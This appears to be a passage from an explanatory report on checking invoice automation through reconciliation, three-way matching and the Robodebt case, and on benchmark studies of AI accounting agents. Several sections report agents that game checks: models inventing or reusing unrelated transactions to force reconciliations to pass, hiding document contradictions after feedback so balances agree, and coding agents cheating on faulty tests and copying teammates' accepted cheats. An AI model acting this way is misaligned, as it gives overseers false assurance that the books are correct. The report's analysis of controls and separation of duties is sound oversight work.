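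Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, requires a model to fail a task if it can complete the task only by breaking the rules. An accounts department would want the same. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft intends the code to guide its models from 2027, so the code is not evidence of how current models behave.

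In the meantime, a company can rely more on permissions than on instructions. The agent's user account should be able to read supplier records and orders but not create or change them. The agent also needs an easy way to stop, such as a tool that returns the invoice to the queue with a reason code. Fixed code can allow a short list of repairs, such as filling in an order number if the order exists, is open and belongs to the same supplier. It can send everything else to a person.

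When no confirmation appears after a save, a bot ends the attempt and the attempt count goes up. An agent may instead click Save again, or open a new form and start over, within the same attempt. The count stays at one, so a list of items with several attempts would not include the duplicate. The code that saves the invoice therefore has to search for an existing record every time the agent tries to save.

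Whether a particular agent stops when it should is something a company can test. The bot's old exceptions are good test cases, because there is already a record of what people did with them. The agent gets copies of these invoices in a test system, and testers compare its decisions with the clerks':

| | Clerks repaired the invoice | Clerks refused the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Agent completes it | Correct if the record matches theirs | Improvised |
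| Agent stops | Costs a clerk's time | Correct |

Testers need both columns, because counting only completed invoices gives an agent that improvises a better score than one that stops, and counting only correct refusals gives a perfect score to an agent that sends everything to people. The right-hand column also needs many cases. Even if the agent correctly stops on all 40 invoices that clerks had refused, its true rate of improvising on such invoices could be as high as 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

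## Reconciling records between two systems

The exception list contains only the invoices the bot failed to complete. To find mistakes among the 955 it marked complete, the company can compare the whole day's work queue with the ledger. This is reconciliation, which means comparing two sets of records of the same events and explaining every difference. Becker, an accounting training company, lists it alongside approvals and segregation of duties in a guide to the Green Book, the internal control standard for US federal agencies.

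A read-back starts from a work item and looks for its record, so it misses any record that has no work item, such as one saved to the live ledger by mistake during a developer's test run. Reconciliation would find that record because it also checks each ledger record for a matching work item.

### Choosing the records

Someone first has to decide which period and which records to compare. Checking Monday's invoices means comparing the work items that the bot marked complete on Monday with the invoices that the ledger stored that day under the bot's user name. Selecting invoices by invoice date would be wrong, because a supplier may have dated the invoice weeks earlier. Filtering by user name excludes the invoices that clerks typed in from the exception list.

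Invoices processed near the end of a period can be dated differently in the two systems. If the bot saves an invoice at 11:59 p.m. on Monday and the accounting system stores it two minutes later, the queue lists it under Monday and the ledger under Tuesday. Setting the daily cutoff at an hour when the bot is idle helps prevent this.

The company should also count the invoices before they reach the queue. In the example, 1,000 invoices arrived by email, and the queue recorded all of them, 955 as complete and 45 as sent to people. If 1,003 had arrived and the queue still held only 1,000, comparing the queue with the ledger would not reveal the three missing invoices.

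The two sources also need to be independent for each field being compared, so that a single mistake can't put the same wrong value in both. The bot sets the status in the queue and the accounting system stores the record, so comparing them is a good check on whether an invoice exists. It is a much weaker check on the amount, because the bot copied that from one to the other. Checking amounts requires a third source, such as the purchase order or the supplier's monthly statement.

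Next, a program has to put the records from both systems in the same format. The queue might contain supplier 0045179, invoice INV-7731, $1,250.00 and 03/04/2026, while the ledger has 45179, 7731, 1250 and 2026-04-03. Simple rules can remove the extra zeros, the prefix and the punctuation and convert the date, but they can also remove characters that distinguish one record from another. If a supplier numbers the invoices of its two branches N-1001 and S-1001, dropping the letters makes two different invoices look like duplicates. The program should keep the original values so a clerk can look at them.

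### Totals, keys and tolerances

The quickest way to compare two systems is with control totals, counts or sums computed in both systems to show whether anything was lost, added or altered. A program can compute them in seconds, so the company can check them after every batch. *Robotic Process Automation to Aid Accounting and Finance Departments* (Otero and Fink, 2020) describes a financial institution whose bots copied transactions from one internal system to another. The bots overloaded the systems with transactions and irrelevant data until normal work became impossible. A count after each batch would probably have revealed the excess much earlier.

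Accountants sometimes add up a field whose sum has no meaning, such as the supplier number. If the bot enters an invoice under supplier 45187 instead of 45179, the invoice count and the total amount still agree, but the sum of the supplier numbers is off by 8.

A control total shows only the net effect of all the errors. To find individual errors, the program has to match the records one by one using a key, which is a field or combination of fields that identifies one record. Here the key is the supplier number and invoice number together. For each work item, the program looks for ledger records with the same key and finds one, several or none. It then lists any ledger records whose key is not in the queue.

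Once two records match on the key, the program compares their other fields. The company may allow a tolerance, a difference small enough to ignore. An amount that the bot copied needs no tolerance, because it should match to the cent. A tolerance makes sense if each system calculates the amount separately. For example, three items at $1.49 each with 7 percent tax cost $4.77 if a system rounds the tax on each item, and $4.78 if it rounds once at the end.

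Tolerances also let errors through. If the company ignores differences of up to $5, the 955 invoices could be wrong by a total of $4,775 a day without anyone looking at them. A supplier that learned the limit could add $4.99 to every bill. A 2 percent limit would allow a $1,000 error on a $50,000 invoice. Companies can set both limits and apply whichever is smaller. Periodically adding up the ignored differences for each supplier also helps, because rounding should produce about as many small overcharges as undercharges. A supplier whose differences all go the same way deserves a closer look.

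Some records don't match one to one even when nothing is wrong. For instance, a company may pay several invoices with a single transfer. If the transfer lists the invoice numbers, the program can add up their amounts and compare the sum with the payment.

Without invoice numbers, a program might search for any set of invoices that adds up to the payment. It will often find one, but it may well be the wrong one. Suppose a supplier has 20 unpaid invoices, all in whole dollars, totaling $24,000. There are 1,048,575 ways to choose one or more of them but at most 24,000 different sums, so on average at least 43 combinations share each possible sum.

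### The invoice example in full

Suppose the suppliers' records put the 955 completed invoices at $1,146,000. The bot entered three of these invoices twice ($500, $800 and $1,100) because it retried after saves that had worked. Another invoice, for $700, never reached the ledger. Text recognition misread $1,250 as $2,150 on another, so the work items add up to $1,146,900. The bot also dropped a zero while typing and saved a $1,000 invoice as $100.

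| | Records | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Work items marked complete | 955 | $1,146,900 |
| Second copies of three invoices | +3 | +$2,400 |
| Invoice missing from the ledger | −1 | −$700 |
| $1,000 saved as $100 | 0 | −$900 |
| New records in the ledger | 957 | $1,147,700 |

A clerk who compares only the counts sees two extra records and will naturally look for two duplicates. Deleting two leaves 955 records on both sides, so the clerk may stop there, with one duplicate still in the ledger and one invoice still missing.

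More detailed comparisons find more of the errors:

| Comparison | Result | Errors it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of records, queue and ledger | 955 and 957 | None; it shows only an excess of 2 |
| Total amount, queue and ledger | $800 more in the ledger | None |
| Supplier and invoice number, queue and ledger | 951 invoices found once, 3 twice, 1 not at all | 3 duplicates and 1 omission |
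| Amounts of those 951, queue and ledger | 950 agree | The invoice saved as $100 |
| Amounts of those 951, suppliers' statements and ledger | 949 agree | Both wrong amounts |

Even with the suppliers' statements, comparing totals is not enough. The ledger total is $1,700 above the suppliers' total, which equals the three duplicates minus the missing invoice, because the two wrong amounts cancel out. A clerk who deletes the duplicates and enters the missing invoice will arrive at 955 records and $1,146,000, the same as the suppliers' figures, but the company will still pay one supplier $900 too much and another $900 too little.

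A net difference can also shrink while the process gets worse. If missing invoices rose from one a day to three, they would offset the three duplicates, so the counts would agree and the bot would appear to be working perfectly. Searching the ledger before each retry prevents the duplicates, so the count alone then shows that an invoice is missing.

Someone then has to explain each difference. The usual classes are these:

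| Class | Typical cause | What to do | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing difference | The ledger stored the record after the period ended | Check that it appears the next day | 0 |
| Omission | A save failed without a message | Enter the invoice | 1 |
| Duplicate | A retry followed a save that had worked | Cancel one copy | 3 |
| Wrong value | A lost keystroke or a misread amount | Correct the record | 2 |
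| Unexplained | Not yet known | Investigate, and keep it on the list | 0 |

A discrepancy should be labeled a "timing difference" only temporarily. If an invoice that was missing on Monday is still missing on Tuesday evening, it is an omission. Unexplained differences also need to be protected from being hidden, because a clerk or an agent in a hurry can enter an adjustment that makes the totals agree without correcting anything.

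The comparison should run before the company pays its suppliers. If the company has 30 days to pay, a daily comparison leaves plenty of time to cancel a duplicate, but a monthly one may not find it until after the company has paid.

### Orders, deliveries and bank statements

Accounts departments used the same idea long before bots. In three-way matching, they compare the purchase order, the record of what arrived and the supplier's invoice before they pay. Suppose the $1,250 invoice is for 50 toner cartridges at $25 each. The buyer entered the order, a warehouse worker counted the boxes and the supplier wrote the invoice, so three people would have to make the same mistake for a wrong amount to match.

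If the accounting system blocked every invoice that failed this match, it could catch all six errors in the example. The misread $2,150 is above the value of the order, and the $100 is below it. A duplicate has no delivery left to match, because the company has already recorded an invoice for everything delivered. The missing invoice eventually shows up as a delivery that no supplier has billed. The errors get past the invented bot because it checks only that the order is open.

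Three-way matching needs an order and a delivery, so it doesn't work for rent or electricity. The company also needs a rule for partial deliveries. If only 40 of the 50 cartridges have arrived, it might hold the whole invoice or pay $1,000 for now. Matching also depends on people making the three records independently. If a warehouse worker copies the quantity from the order without opening the boxes, the system still shows three matching records even though nobody has counted the cartridges.

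In a bank reconciliation, the company compares its own record of its account with the bank's. Most of the differences are usually harmless:

| | Bank statement | Company ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | $91,500 | $84,000 |
| Cheques that suppliers have not cashed yet | −$9,200 | – |
| Deposit that the bank has not credited yet | +$1,650 | – |
| Bank fee that the company has not recorded yet | – | −$50 |
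| Adjusted balance | $83,950 | $83,950 |

The cheques and the deposit are timing differences, which should disappear by themselves. The fee is an omission that someone has to enter. Protiviti, a consulting firm, recommends RPA for this work because the rules are clear and the data is well structured. Bots compare the cheques a company has issued with those that have cleared, and pass any anomalies to people. The firm warns that bots work poorly if the data format changes often.

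Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Audit of Electronic Invoices with a Software Robot*, describe a bot that reconciles invoices at Chi Mei Medical Center, a hospital in Taiwan. Suppliers that use electronic invoices must upload them to a government platform. After the auditors go home, a UiPath bot logs in to the platform, downloads the invoice data into a spreadsheet and compares it with the hospital's accounting data. The auditors then need to confirm only the inconsistencies. Checking a paper invoice by hand had taken about a minute or more.

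This is a good choice of sources because the platform's data comes from the suppliers and does not pass through the hospital's typing or text recognition. However, some older suppliers still send paper invoices, which the bot can't check. The study also gives little evidence about accuracy, since it does not report how many inconsistencies the bot found, how many were real or how many it missed. Staff costs fell from 1,457,640 to 1,311,876 Taiwan dollars, a drop of exactly 10 percent, which looks more like an estimate than a measurement.

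### Differences that are not errors

A false mismatch is a difference between two records that are both correct. A late save, an unusual invoice format or different rounding can cause one. Because real errors are rare, false mismatches can outnumber them. On a normal day, comparing the queue with the ledger should turn up five real errors: the three duplicates, the missing invoice and the $100 error. If formatting problems produce a false mismatch for 2 percent of the other 950 invoices, the clerk receives 19 more cases, and only 5 of the 24 are real. After opening several harmless cases in a row, the clerk may stop reading them carefully.

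Widening the tolerance is a poor solution because it hides real errors along with the false mismatches. Grouping the false mismatches by cause is usually better. If one supplier's invoice prefix produces 12 of the 19, one new formatting rule removes all 12.

A clerk can dismiss a false mismatch in a minute if the company has not yet acted on it. A false mismatch does much more damage when it triggers an automatic response, such as deducting the difference from the supplier's next payment.

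### Australia's Robodebt scheme

From about July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services checked the income declared by people who had received welfare benefits against the tax office's records, and treated many of the differences as debts. The scheme became known as Robodebt.

Robodebt is relevant here because its comparison of two agencies' records was faulty. It was automated data matching, not RPA, since a program compared the records under fixed rules without operating anyone's screens. It did not use artificial intelligence either, as Anton van den Hengel, director of a research centre in Adelaide, told Bushell-Embling (2023) in *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*.

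People on benefits had to declare their earnings for each fortnight, and the law set their benefit by that amount. The tax office had only what each employer reported paying over a longer period, often the whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the program divided the annual income evenly among the fortnights of the year and compared the result with each fortnight's declaration. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to show that they had not under-reported their income, and demanded the money back if they could not.

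A hypothetical woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and receives a benefit for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly declares no income while on the benefit, but averaging her earnings over the year gives her $1,000 in every fortnight. If, for simplicity, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight, the program calculates an overpayment of $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 in total, even though she owes nothing. Robodebt could also add a 10 percent penalty, in this case $585.

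Her employer's report and her own declarations are both accurate, but comparing them fails because they cover different periods. No formatting rule can recover fortnightly earnings from an annual total, and averaging works only for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. People on benefits often have casual or seasonal work. Students' academic year also differs from the tax year, as the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy.

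The Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021) declared such debt decisions invalid if the government relied only on averaged tax data. The government needed further evidence, such as signs that the person had probably earned a constant income.

Matching records by employer name made some Robodebt debts larger. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that the system sometimes failed to match employers' names and counted the same earnings twice, according to the overview chapter reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). This could happen if a café worker declared income from "Joe's Café" and the tax office recorded it under the name of the company that owned the café. A business registration number would have been a safer key than a name.

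For years before Robodebt, the department compared tax data with declarations and used a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year, officers reviewed about 20,000 of the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They checked each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact payment dates. From September 2016, the new system sent 20,000 notices a week.

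This change was probably more harmful than the averaging alone. An officer who saw an averaged figure of $1,000 beside a declaration of zero could ask the employer when the woman had worked. Robodebt instead treated silence as confirmation, and many people had not seen the letter because the department often wrote to addresses that were several years old. Others went online and correctly confirmed their annual income, with no warning that the system would average it. People who disputed the figure might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

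The department had early evidence that this would happen, because only about 40 percent of people made contact in the 2015 pilots. In Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the Royal Commission concludes that, at full scale, 60 percent of cases could be expected to end in debts that were probably inaccurate. The actual share of averaged debts was higher. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those in the online system.

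A small test could have shown the problem before the full launch. If officers had picked 200 mismatches at random and obtained the payslips from employers, they could have counted how many people had been overpaid. A company can test a new reconciliation the same way, by having a clerk investigate a sample of the mismatches before a program acts on any of them.

Better testing might not have stopped Robodebt, though. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and the proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging. In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled colleagues at another department while they were preparing the proposal in 2015. The other intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government agencies, during an investigation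 in 2017.

That year, the Ombudsman concluded that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available. This may have been true in the narrow sense that the program divided and subtracted correctly. But checking that a program follows its own rules can't show whether those rules produce correct results.

The government eventually cancelled every debt that relied on averaging. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, gives the same totals as Murphy did five years earlier. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,100 each, and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Beach also approved a new settlement with a compensation fund of A$475 million.

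Two other sources give amounts within 2 percent of the court's. The overview in Tasmanian Times puts the refunds at A$746 million and the cancelled debts at A$1.751 billion, and a Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice* (2022), estimates the debts at A$1.73 billion. The number of people varies more: University of Sydney (2023) counts 794,000 debts against about 526,000 people, presumably because it includes a wider group.

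None of these figures measures how many mismatches were false. The government cancelled the debts because averaging could not prove them. Some of the people did owe something, though nobody seems to know how many.

Debt notices under Robodebt did not explain how the department had calculated the amount. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies make the rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts and give people a clear way to have a decision reviewed. A company reconciling supplier invoices could show the supplier both records and the calculation before it deducts anything.

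### Errors that leave both sides in agreement

Robodebt found differences where there was no error. Reconciliation can also miss real errors, because some leave no difference to find.

The misread invoice is one example, since the queue and the ledger both contain $2,150. A bank reconciliation has the same weakness. If the company pays a duplicate invoice, its ledger and its bank statement both show two payments, and the balances agree. The bank's record proves that the money left the account, but it is no evidence that the company owed it. A supplier's statement won't reveal an overcharge either, because it shows the same inflated price as the invoice. Only the order or the contract can reveal it.

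An error can also be in a field that nobody compares. If the bot books a roof repair as office supplies, the supplier, invoice number and amount still match. The company pays the right sum but charges it to the wrong budget. Comparing more fields would catch this if the other source contains them, but a supplier's statement won't show which of the customer's budgets should cover the bill. Each extra field can also produce false mismatches, so it makes sense to start with the fields that determine who gets paid, how much and when.

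Finally, some events leave no trace in either system. If the spam filter removes an invoice before it becomes a work item, neither the queue nor the ledger contains it. The supplier's next statement would show it, but only if the supplier sends statements and someone reads them. Comparing invoices also can't reveal an email that a bot or an agent sent to the wrong supplier, because the email leaves no invoice record. The company would have to check the mail server's log.

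### Records that an agent made

The comparison does not need to change when a computer-use agent replaces the bot, because it uses only the records, not the steps that produced them. An agent might take a different route through the accounting system for every invoice, but each invoice will still have zero, one or two records in the ledger.

Reconciliation is a reliable check only if the agent supplies neither of the records being compared. If the agent skips a blurred invoice and also writes the list of the day's invoices, it may leave that invoice off the list too. The list and the ledger would then agree, although both are missing an invoice. A separate program should therefore build the list from the mailbox, numbering each attachment before the agent starts. A scheduled program with its own read-only account should export the ledger, because an agent that downloads and tidies the export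 could change the records being checked.

Amounts need more care with an agent than with the bot. The bot typed an amount that a separate text-recognition program had read, and the work item kept a copy of it. An agent may read the invoice image and type the amount directly, leaving no separate record to compare with the ledger. Having a second program read the image independently would catch many of the agent's errors, but if a stain makes a 1 look like a 7, both may misread the amount. The purchase order is the better source for checking because it does not depend on the image.

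The agent also needs its own user name. If it shares one with a clerk, nobody can separate its records from the clerk's, and the counts won't match even on a day without errors.

An agent may cause more false mismatches than a scripted bot. The bot enters every invoice number in the same format, while an agent might type "7731" one day and "INV 7731" the next. Formatting rules can handle the variations someone has thought of. It is more reliable to have fixed code fill in the supplier and invoice numbers used to match records, so that the agent never types them.

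## When the agent does the reconciling itself

A company can also hand the whole reconciliation to an agent, giving it access to the work queue, the ledger and the suppliers' statements and asking it to find and clear the differences. Because an agent chooses its own steps, it can invent an entry to remove a difference, which a bot can do only if someone programmed it to.

In the invoice example, the ledger total is $800 higher than the queue total. An agent could post an $800 adjustment that no invoice supports, or delete a genuine $800 invoice. Both are forced matches, which are corrections made to remove a difference rather than because the evidence supports them.

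The agent could also notice that the ledger contains one $800 invoice twice and cancel the second copy. This correction is right, and afterwards both systems show $1,146,900. But the ledger still contains two other duplicates worth $1,600 in total, lacks a $700 invoice, and has a $1,000 invoice saved as $100. These four errors add up to zero, so an agent whose only goal is to make the totals agree would stop here and leave them uncorrected. It would also miss the invoice misread as $2,150, because that amount is the same in both systems.

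### A year of real books

In July 2025 Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, a test in which models closed the books of a real software company month by month for a year. Penrose compared the models' balances with a certified public accountant's. The best model's accuracy started above 95 percent but later fell below 85 percent. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 percent of the accountant's after the first month. Later, balances were off by more than 15 percent, or about half a million dollars.

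Errors accumulate because each month's closing balance is the next month's opening balance, so a wrong entry in March affects every later balance until someone corrects it. Even so, twelve errors of 1 percent in the same direction would add up to only about 12 percent, so the errors made in later months were probably larger than those in the first. The models sometimes recorded transactions before they had correctly interpreted the source data, and then had difficulty correcting the mistakes.

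Penrose also had the models check the ledger's cash balance against the bank's. When the two did not agree, models sometimes used unrelated transactions to make up the difference and pass the check. Anyone who looked only at the result would have thought the account was reconciled.

This is a 2025 result from one company, and Penrose does not seem to have published a rerun with newer models. It shows that agents sometimes force matches, but it is weak evidence of how often they do so in late 2026.

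*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 160 month-end tasks from ten invented companies. Accountants wrote the tasks and an average of 14 grading criteria for each. On the 61 reconciliation tasks, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 59.4 percent of the criteria. No model got more than 2.6 percent of the 160 tasks completely right in all eight attempts. These scores probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary books, because the researchers chose to keep the companies whose tasks had been hardest for earlier models.

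In one of their published examples, the reconciliation failed even though the model invented no entries. The task was to reconcile a law firm's record of client cost advances (expenses the firm pays for a client and expects to recover) with the matching general ledger account, and to check whether the firm had put its costs in the right accounts. Muse Spark 1.1 found a balance of $0.00 on both sides, reported that they reconciled, and recommended no dollar adjustment. But the firm had booked $23,500 of contract attorneys' fees as an expense when they belonged in the cost advance account.

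The model had found the bills but not opened the document that determined how to treat them. It then took the zero balance as evidence that nothing was missing, but the two sides agreed because the same $23,500 was missing from both.

Comparing amounts would also miss many of the errors in *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026), which asked models to write accounting entries for cryptocurrency transactions. In the best of three attempts, the amounts matched the right answer 97.8 percent of the time. But the best model got the whole entry right at least once in three attempts on only 56.8 percent of tasks. Most of the remaining errors were wrong accounts or missing lines.

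### Right entries, wrong balance sheet

An agent's summary of the books can be wrong even when its entries are right. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 710 bundles of documents from invented businesses. A bundle might contain invoices, bank statements, contracts and some irrelevant papers. The model had to write the accounting entries, cite the documents behind each one, and report the final balance sheet, which lists what the business owns and owes.

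In 230 of the bundles, the documents contradicted each other. In one, a business had charged a customer no sales tax based on an expired exemption certificate. The right response was to name the contradiction and produce no balance sheet.

For the other 480 bundles, the researchers scored both the balance sheet that the model reported and one that a program calculated by applying the model's own entries to the opening balances.

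| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Rebuilt balance sheet correct | Entries submitted, as a share of the number expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
| Grok 4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

In the last four rows, the reported balance sheet scored 26 to 41 points below the rebuilt one. These models often wrote entries that led to the right balance sheet and then reported a different one. Grok's small gap is not evidence of good performance, since it left out more than half of the entries.

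The citations were worse than the amounts. In a smaller test with Gemini 3 Flash, 52 percent of the entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions on citing carefully lowered that share by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4. These errors largely defeat the purpose of citations, because a clerk who opens the cited invoice to check an entry finds a different transaction.

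None of the six models was among the best by late 2026, and GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting. On the other hand, the documents were clean text, without the stains, missing pages and inconsistent names of real paperwork.

### Sending the difference back

For three of the models, Tumpati and colleagues also had a program compare the reported balance sheet with the rebuilt one and send the model any difference in each section. For example, a model might be told that it had reported current assets of $48,500 while its entries implied $51,300. The model could then revise its answer once, without being shown the correct balance sheet.

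The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 points, but the models became worse at naming contradictions. Of the 23 contradictory bundles, Gemini 3 Flash got 3 fewer right (13 points), Qwen 4 fewer (17 points) and Claude Haiku 12 fewer (52 points). Gemini's loss could be chance. A second round of feedback gave Gemini about four more correct balance sheets among the 120 sound bundles but two more failures among the contradictory ones. This brought its total loss to 5 bundles, which is unlikely to be chance.

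The paper's explanation is convincing. If the model missed a contradiction in its first answer, the program replied with the differences between balances. That reply prompts the model to make the numbers agree, but not to recheck whether the documents can agree.

The feedback leaves an accounts department worse off, even if contradictory documents are rare, because it removes errors that were easy to find but adds some that are hard to find. A program can already detect when a reported total differs from the sum of the entries. When a model hides a contradiction, the resulting books balance, so the program can't detect the error.

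For totals, the company can avoid the trade-off by having code add up the agent's entries and ignoring the total the agent reports. This would have given Gemini 3 Flash most of its improvement without another message to the model.

Code can't explain a duplicate or missing invoice as easily, so it may make sense to send the mismatch to an agent. The message should list the individual records, such as "Supplier 45179's invoice 7731 has two ledger records", because an agent told only that "The ledger is $800 too high" may just look for $800. The agent also needs to be able to answer that the documents contradict each other or that it can't explain the difference. It is probably best to ask about contradictions before the agent sees any differences, and to keep that answer whatever happens later. Tumpati and colleagues did not test these variations.

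The instructions should also avoid suggesting that a zero difference is enough. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent did it anyway. When the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone did it. "The account is reconciled when the difference is zero" is a very similar sentence, and it seems natural enough that someone could easily put it in an accounting agent's instructions.

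### An agent that rarely closes the books

An agent may also neglect reconciliation when it has other work to do. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026), eleven models each ran a simulated lending company for up to 132 months. Each month, they could close the books, try to raise money or do nothing. Two finance professionals who also played spent 94.3 percent of their actions closing the books, while the models averaged 12.5 percent. The paper's table gives an average of 19.3 percent, which includes the human players.

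The humans also kept the company solvent in every game, while most of the models' games ended when the cash ran out. But closing the books more often did not reliably help a model survive. Claude Haiku 4.5 spent 26.4 percent of its actions closing the books and survived in one game out of five, while Gemini 3.1 Pro spent 10 percent and survived in half of its games.

In this game, closing the books is a single command that always returns accurate statements, so the game tests only whether a model asks for a reconciliation, not whether it can do one. The human players had the same number of years of experience as the two experts who checked the simulation for realism, so they may have been the same people. If so, they knew the game unusually well.

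The invented company can easily avoid this problem by having a scheduler start the comparison every evening, so the agent never has to decide whether reconciling is worthwhile.

### Who enters, who compares and who corrects

The maker-checker rule that accounting departments apply to people makes sense for agents too. An agent that can enter invoices, compare them with the ledger and post corrections can remove the evidence of its own mistakes, even if it does not set out to. For the invented company, the division might look like this:

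| Task | Who does it | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Enter invoices | Entry agent | Can create invoices, but not cancel or adjust them |
| Compare the queue, the ledger and the suppliers' statements | Fixed program | Nothing |
| Find the cause of each difference | Investigating agent | Nothing; it proposes a correction and cites the records |
| Post the correction | A person, or fixed code for a few simple cases | Can cancel and correct invoices |

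The three duplicates are simple cases. Fixed code can cancel the second copy of each if both records have the same supplier, invoice number and amount, both came from the entry agent's user name, and the company has paid neither. The missing invoice can go back to the entry agent, whose code searches the ledger before saving. For the $1,000 invoice saved as $100, a person should open the original invoice and approve the correction.

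After the corrections, the program exports the ledger again and repeats the comparison. This would expose an invented $800 adjustment, because it has no supplier and invoice number matching a work item. An agent could still force a match by changing the queue to fit the ledger, so the investigating agent's access to the queue also needs to be read-only.

The agent could run the comparison itself with a tool, but some evidence weighs against letting it decide whether to do so. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) had agents audit the tax filings of invented Brazilian companies. In each company's records, the researchers planted one error that fixed rules could find, such as a duplicate posting, and one that required judgment.

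The agents could run the fixed rules at any time, and their instructions mentioned this. On their own, the rules caught the first type of error in 28 of 30 companies, while the better of the two main agents caught it only 58 percent of the time. In about 40 percent of runs, the agents used up their 60 allowed tool calls without reporting anything. Adding the better agent's findings to a full list from the rules cut the expected cost of missed errors and false alarms from about 9,140 to 5,070 Brazilian reais per company.

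In a later test, a stronger set of rules did better than every agent. The cheapest of the arrangements compared at the end used a model only to read scanned pages and left the checking to the rules. Theodoro and Theodoro call these results exploratory. In the first test, the agents could open a file with hints about the planted errors, which should have helped them. The researchers wrote both the rules and the errors, which probably made the rules look better than they would in a real company.

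### Whether a second model is a separate checker

The investigating agent has different permissions from the entry agent, so it can't post its own corrections. That separation works even if both agents run on the same model. But the investigating agent may not notice the entry agent's mistakes, because two models can misread the same document in the same way.

Benchek and colleagues found examples of this in models from different companies. In one task, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of a new lease as the total for the whole business. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 both took a wrong cost variance from the same source and posted it. *Crypto Accounting Bench* reports that all the model families had trouble with the same kinds of accounting judgment, and describes this as consistent with a shared limitation.

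Suppose the entry agent gets 10 invoices wrong out of 1,000, and a second model checks the entries and catches 90 percent of errors. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, one wrong invoice remains. If 5 of the 10 errors come from documents that mislead both models, the checker misses those 5 and probably catches most of the others, so 5 or 6 wrong invoices remain. A company that measured the checker on random typing errors would still see a catch rate of 90 percent, so it should test the checker on mistakes the entry agent has made.

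Using a checker model from another company may help somewhat, but such checkers still tended to approve bad work in the experiments by Andrade and colleagues. Giving the checker different evidence, such as the purchase order and the delivery record, seems more promising.

A checker can also raise so many false alarms that nobody reads them. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) asked models whether the financial statements of large US companies were numerically consistent, and gave them a checklist of relationships to examine. In nine of the fourteen complete runs, the model reported errors in 95 to 100 percent of the clean statements. One run had no false alarms and caught every planted error, but it caught 79 percent when the statements contained rounded figures, as real ones do. Most of the relationships on the checklist are sums that a program can check directly.

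Evidence is mixed on whether models favour their own work. The research group Epoch AI found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that recent models preferred their own output to better work by people. The tasks came from Epoch AI's own work, not bookkeeping. If the same preference applies to invoices, an agent choosing between its own entry and a clerk's correction may keep its own entry even when the correction is right.

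Benchek and colleagues found no sign of a large bias in their grading model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. It scored its own answers at 37.1 percent, which would have placed it around seventh among the models tested. This is weak evidence, because people would have to grade the same answers to show whether that score was too generous. The grader's accuracy on other models' answers is more informative. It agreed with the majority of three experts on 97.1 percent of 1,687 judgments and passed only 28 of the 867 criteria that the experts considered unmet.

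That is far better than the judges that worked from screenshots did, probably because the accountants had written down what a correct answer must contain, often to the cent. An investigating agent should get equally specific questions, such as "Does the amount match order 45017?" rather than "Is this entry correct?", because they leave less room for favouritism.

Agents that see each other's work can also copy bad solutions. In the programming experiments reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, some agents worked in teams with a shared file of earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Labelling the cheat as rejected did little to prevent cheating. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared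 with 2 percent of the others.

A shared log of past corrections could have the same effect in an accounts department. If one agent forces a match, the difference disappears and the log shows the case as closed, so the next agent with a similar difference has an example to follow. Some past cases are useful because they show, for example, that one supplier always adds a prefix to its invoice numbers. A person can turn these lessons into written rules for the agents without giving them access to the log.

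## How many people it takes to check the work

A company that automates its invoices still needs people to fix exceptions, explain differences between the queue and the ledger, and look for errors that the automatic checks miss. Few firms have published how many people this takes. Wornow and colleagues, who built the ECLAIR system, give figures for two organisations.

### Two organisations' staffing figures

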